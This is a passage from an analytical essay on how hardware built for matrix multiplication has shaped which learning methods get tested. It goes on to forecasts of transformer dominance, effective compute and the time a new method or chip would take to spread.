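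In this case, researchers had to recast the method as matrix multiplication before they could test it at that size. This did little harm, because the many small, restricted parameter changes add up to an unrestricted one. But evolution strategies have a disadvantage on any chip. Backpropagation works out how to adjust every parameter using about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, while each trial in an evolution strategy gives a single score for all the parameters together. Evolution strategies look most useful when only a score is available, such as one mark for a long answer. Nobody has shown that they can train a large language model from scratch at a competitive cost.

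### Spikes and other learning rules

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the largest spiking language models. Its two versions, published in September 2025, have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The team started from existing Qwen transformers and trained them on about 150 billion more tokens, using GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The results were close to those of ordinary open models, though the smaller version lost some of the quality of the Qwen model it was built from.

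During that training, the program represented spike counts as integers and used ordinary matrix multiplication instead of sending spikes one at a time. Developers can later convert the integers into spikes for a neuromorphic chip. This is a good demonstration that spikes can carry a language model's calculations, but it doesn't test a network that learns through spikes on hardware made for them, and nobody has tested such a network at this scale.

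Some other rules keep ordinary units but change how the error reaches them. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards, which is awkward in a brain or an analog chip. Feedback alignment sends them through fixed random connection strengths instead. This is also matrix multiplication, so GPUs run it without difficulty. In 2018, researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested feedback alignment and several related rules on ImageNet photographs, and all did far worse than backpropagation in comparable networks. Researchers have improved such rules since, but unsuitable hardware does not explain the 2018 results.

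The case that hardware has prevented a fair test is stronger for equilibrium propagation. In this method, the network settles into a stable state, the training procedure nudges its output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each connection then changes according to how the activity at its two ends differed between the two settled states. A suitable analog circuit would settle by itself, through its own physics. A GPU has to simulate the settling with many rounds of matrix multiplication for every example, so it does much more work than it would with backpropagation to make a similar adjustment.

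Researchers have mostly tested equilibrium propagation on small images. Predictive coding, which also needs repeated rounds of settling, has trained networks of more than 100 layers, but on simple classification tasks. If either rule scored poorly on a GPU when given the same running time as backpropagation, that would be weak evidence of how it would perform on an analog chip. Researchers could also let the network settle on a GPU for as long as it needs, which would be slow, but a poor score would then be evidence against the rule itself.

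### Will AI agents search more widely?

AI agents now help design neural networks. They could make unpopular ideas easier to try, but they can also repeat researchers' habits. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that kept modifying its best design so far and took fewer risks after failures. The paper suggests requiring the agent to try something new every few experiments, regardless of how likely it seems to succeed, and developing several different designs in parallel. These suggestions come from a single run, so they are still hypotheses.

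*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt at variety. Its 16 AI agents had different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering, and each kept private notes so that they wouldn't all adopt the same approach. They searched only for new forms of linear attention, which are close to methods that already run well on GPUs. An agent looking for a new learning rule will face the same obstacle as a human researcher if it can run experiments only on chips built for matrix multiplication.

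## What does the loop mean for forecasts of AI progress?

If human researchers and AI agents can test new methods only on chips built for matrix multiplication, the transformer should be hard to displace. The machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether anything will displace it by the end of 2026.

### The wager on the transformer

Frankle has bet Rush that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold "the state-of-the-art position" on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* lets people trade on the outcome with play money. Metaculus (2024) instead collects forecasts, on a question written by the users will_aldred and elifland.

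| Date | Site | Probability that the transformer wins |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% |
| Earlier in 2025 | Metaculus | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| October–November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

The sites differ so much partly because neither has a strong way of correcting mistakes. Only 19 people had made a forecast on Metaculus, and a Manifold trader who thinks 64% is too low has to tie up play money until 2027 to profit.

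People also have to guess what "Transformer-like" means. One Manifold user asked Rush whether mixtures of experts count and reported that they do if the experts are transformers. The wager's short text has no rule for hybrids, which replace most attention layers with something else.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a question about artificial general intelligence, has a more precise definition of a transformer. Attention layers must do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear easily meets this definition, but it wouldn't if only full attention counted, because only a quarter of its mixing layers use full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses attention in 6 of its 29 mixing layers and Mamba-2 in the rest, so it qualifies only if Mamba-2 is a kind of linear attention. Dao and Gu's own derivation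 suggests that it is. Two forecasters who expect the same models could still give opposite answers if they classify Mamba-2 differently.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle is very likely to win. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are both transformers, and even hybrid models still use some attention.

His victory would be little evidence about the feedback loop, since the transformer should win whether it is the best method or only the best supported one. But some traders do rely on the loop. In an older Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, one trader bet on the transformer because they doubted that laboratories would pay for a large training run on a new design.

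### Multiplying chips by algorithms

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply the growth in computation used to train the largest models by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computation grows about fivefold a year and efficiency roughly two- to sixfold. Forecasters call the product effective compute, and on these figures it grows 10- to 30-fold a year.

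Multiplying the rates is a reasonable way to describe the past. To predict the future this way, a forecaster has to assume that one rate would stay the same if the other changed, and the feedback loop makes that doubtful.

Researchers estimate efficiency from existing models, and few laboratories will train a large model with a method that runs slowly on their chips. The estimates therefore describe progress among methods that suit GPUs and TPUs, and can't show how fast efficiency would have grown on other hardware.

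The estimates also count operations, not time. FlashAttention made training faster without reducing the operations a model nominally needs, so its benefit appears as growth in computation, as if the chips had improved. Mamba-2's block algorithm runs faster but does more arithmetic, so it counts as a step backwards by this measure.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their main model treats an improvement as equally useful at every scale. They checked whether newer methods also gained more from extra computation, but found little sign of it in their data.

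In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains by removing improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had each cut computation by a factor of less than two. With all of them in place, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, the older recurrent network. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total saving to a factor of about 76, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

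They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, but to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to about 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in computation |
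|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of what forecasters counted as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from two changes and a large increase in computation.

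The experiments are weak evidence for such a large claim, because the biggest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters and the final figure is for about 100,000 times more computation than the LSTM tests used. The feedback loop may also have affected the comparison. Counting operations corrects for LSTMs running slowly on GPUs, but not for the years of tuning they didn't get after researchers moved to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

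### What happens if computation grows more slowly

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers with growing training budgets gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM. The same series shows no annual gain when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its models are always twice as efficient as that baseline.

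Forecasts of a slowdown change a lot if efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a trend in which training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. Suppose that growth falls to 1.5-fold. A forecaster who treats budgets and efficiency as independent would still expect efficiency to grow 63% a year, and effective compute to grow about 15-fold in three years. But if efficiency depends on scale, as these experiments suggest, it would grow only about 15% a year, and effective compute would grow about 5-fold over the same three years.

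Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that computation would grow more slowly from perhaps 2029, because of limits on investment or chip factories. It suggested that AI progress might slow two or three years later.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, now accepts that scale explains a good part of the measured gains. But he points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is more likely to explain that improvement, as Millidge (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

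Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the two explanations directly. They trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so a new design didn't need new text to be useful. These runs were also small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of text matters less for large models. They also argue that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made it possible to use more computation.

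Better training text should help any method that learns from text, whatever chip it runs on. If Patel and Han are right, less algorithmic progress depends on current hardware than the total suggests.

Computation still seems to matter most for the leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025, and attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to the computation used to train them. Efficiency mattered more for weaker models. Among major developers' models, the smallest to reach a fairly low score at the end of the period used one-fiftieth of the computation that the smallest had used at the start.

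### When AI does the research

Some forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development so much that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after models had gained 16 points on the index, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they also expect the productivity gain per point to be rising.

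Their threshold assumes that better algorithms and more computation raise capabilities in the same way, which they acknowledge may be wrong if better algorithms help more at larger scale. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers couldn't count on growing computing budgets to make earlier ideas more useful, so they would have to find new ideas that work well at the existing scale. Ho thinks this makes runaway progress less likely, but he doesn't rule it out because AI might also improve the training data.

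### How quickly could a better method take over?

Suppose somebody discovers a method in January 2027 that needs a tenth as much training computation as the transformer. Its effect on AI progress would depend heavily on which chips it needs.

If a new method makes training ten times as efficient and runs well on existing chips, any laboratory that knows the method can get the full gain from the accelerators it already owns by changing its software. With computation growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so the discovery would equal about ten months of ordinary progress. Outsiders might have no warning, because a laboratory could keep the method secret until it released a model.

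*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Wilson, 2026) describes a training method that needs no new chip. The method makes a transformer deeper as training proceeds, for instance by passing the data through the same layers more times. A 7.4-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less computation, and the advantage grew with scale. Some of that reduction probably comes from other improvements since GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

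A method that needs a new chip would take much longer. The table below gives a rough timetable, in months, for the first large model. It uses two design times: the middle of the typical range reported by Tom's Hardware, and the time OpenAI took to design Jalapeño. The six months for making the first chips also comes from published reports, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Existing chips | Existing chips, AI-written kernels | New chip | New chip, faster design |
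|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and tuning kernels | 6 | 1 | During manufacture | During manufacture |
| Designing the chip | – | – | 21 | 9 |
| Making the first chips | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Testing and installing them | – | – | 6 | 4 |
| Trial runs and main training run | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **15** | **10** | **42** | **28** |

The first large model would arrive in spring 2028 on existing chips, or in late 2027 if AI wrote the kernels. On a new chip, it would arrive in mid-2030, or in spring 2029 if AI sped up the design. AI saves more months with the new chip, but it can't eliminate manufacturing time. It could help more by showing that a slow method needed only a better kernel, not a new chip.

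Widespread use would take longer still. If each new chip did the work of ten existing accelerators, the maker would have to build a million to match ten million existing ones. A company that made 150,000 in its first year and doubled its output each year would need about three years.

Existing methods would also improve during the wait. If their efficiency tripled every year, it would rise about 47-fold in 42 months, and the new method's tenfold lead would become a large deficit. This estimate is too pessimistic if much of the growth comes from better data, which the new method could also use. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer model designs improved efficiency by only about 24% a year. At that rate, the new method would still have nearly a fivefold lead in mid-2030.

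The longer wait would give forecasters time to notice a new chip, because a company making one has to raise money, hire engineers and reserve space in a factory. Journalists were writing about Etched's transformer chip and OpenAI's Jalapeño long before either was in use. A large laboratory would struggle to hide a new chip that it was making in large numbers, though it could hide a new learning method.

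These timings also help with shorter forecasts. Manifold's market *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15% in April 2026, though very few people had traded on it. Almost all of that 15% should come from methods that run on existing chips, because a chip that a company started designing in 2026 is unlikely to be ready in time.

### Will the current approach be enough?

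Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, thinks computation drives progress. In *Reflections on 2025*, he recalls spending months designing neural networks by hand, until in early 2021 a simple system with far more training computation did better. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. That date leaves little time for a new kind of chip, so his forecast depends almost entirely on methods that run on current hardware.

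Others surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

Hooker is among the best-known sceptics of scaling. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether bigger models are always better, and therefore whether governments should regulate models by the computation used to train them. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link between computation and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. It points out that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text, not how well it does useful tasks. It also gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms BLOOM (176 billion parameters) and Falcon (180 billion).

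Those examples are better evidence about model size than about computation. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule. BLOOM's developers used only 366 billion tokens, or about 4 × 10²³ operations, so Llama took more computation to train even though it is the smaller model. Falcon is a stronger example, because it used about five times as much computation as Llama. But Falcon is an older model, and the results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that developers can match old models with little computation but still need a lot of it to lead.

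In February 2026, Hooker said that most laboratories wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture" (Kahn 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). AI has improved a great deal since then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

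This is strong evidence against a general stall, but weaker evidence against Hooker's narrower point about making models bigger. Patel and Han attribute many of the past two years' gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In the essay, Hooker expected progress from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Even if the current approach can reach a forecaster's target, an alternative could get there faster or at lower cost.

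Hooker's new company, Adaption Labs, is trying to build models that keep learning without expensive retraining. One of its ideas is to leave a model's parameters unchanged and have the model choose among small add-on models for each task. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, has also founded a company to work on continuous learning. Despite her argument about the hardware lottery, Hooker is using existing hardware. She told Kahn that her co-founder "makes GPUs go extremely fast." If Adaption Labs' approach succeeds, it could spread through software, and forecasters would not be able to anticipate it by watching for a new chip.
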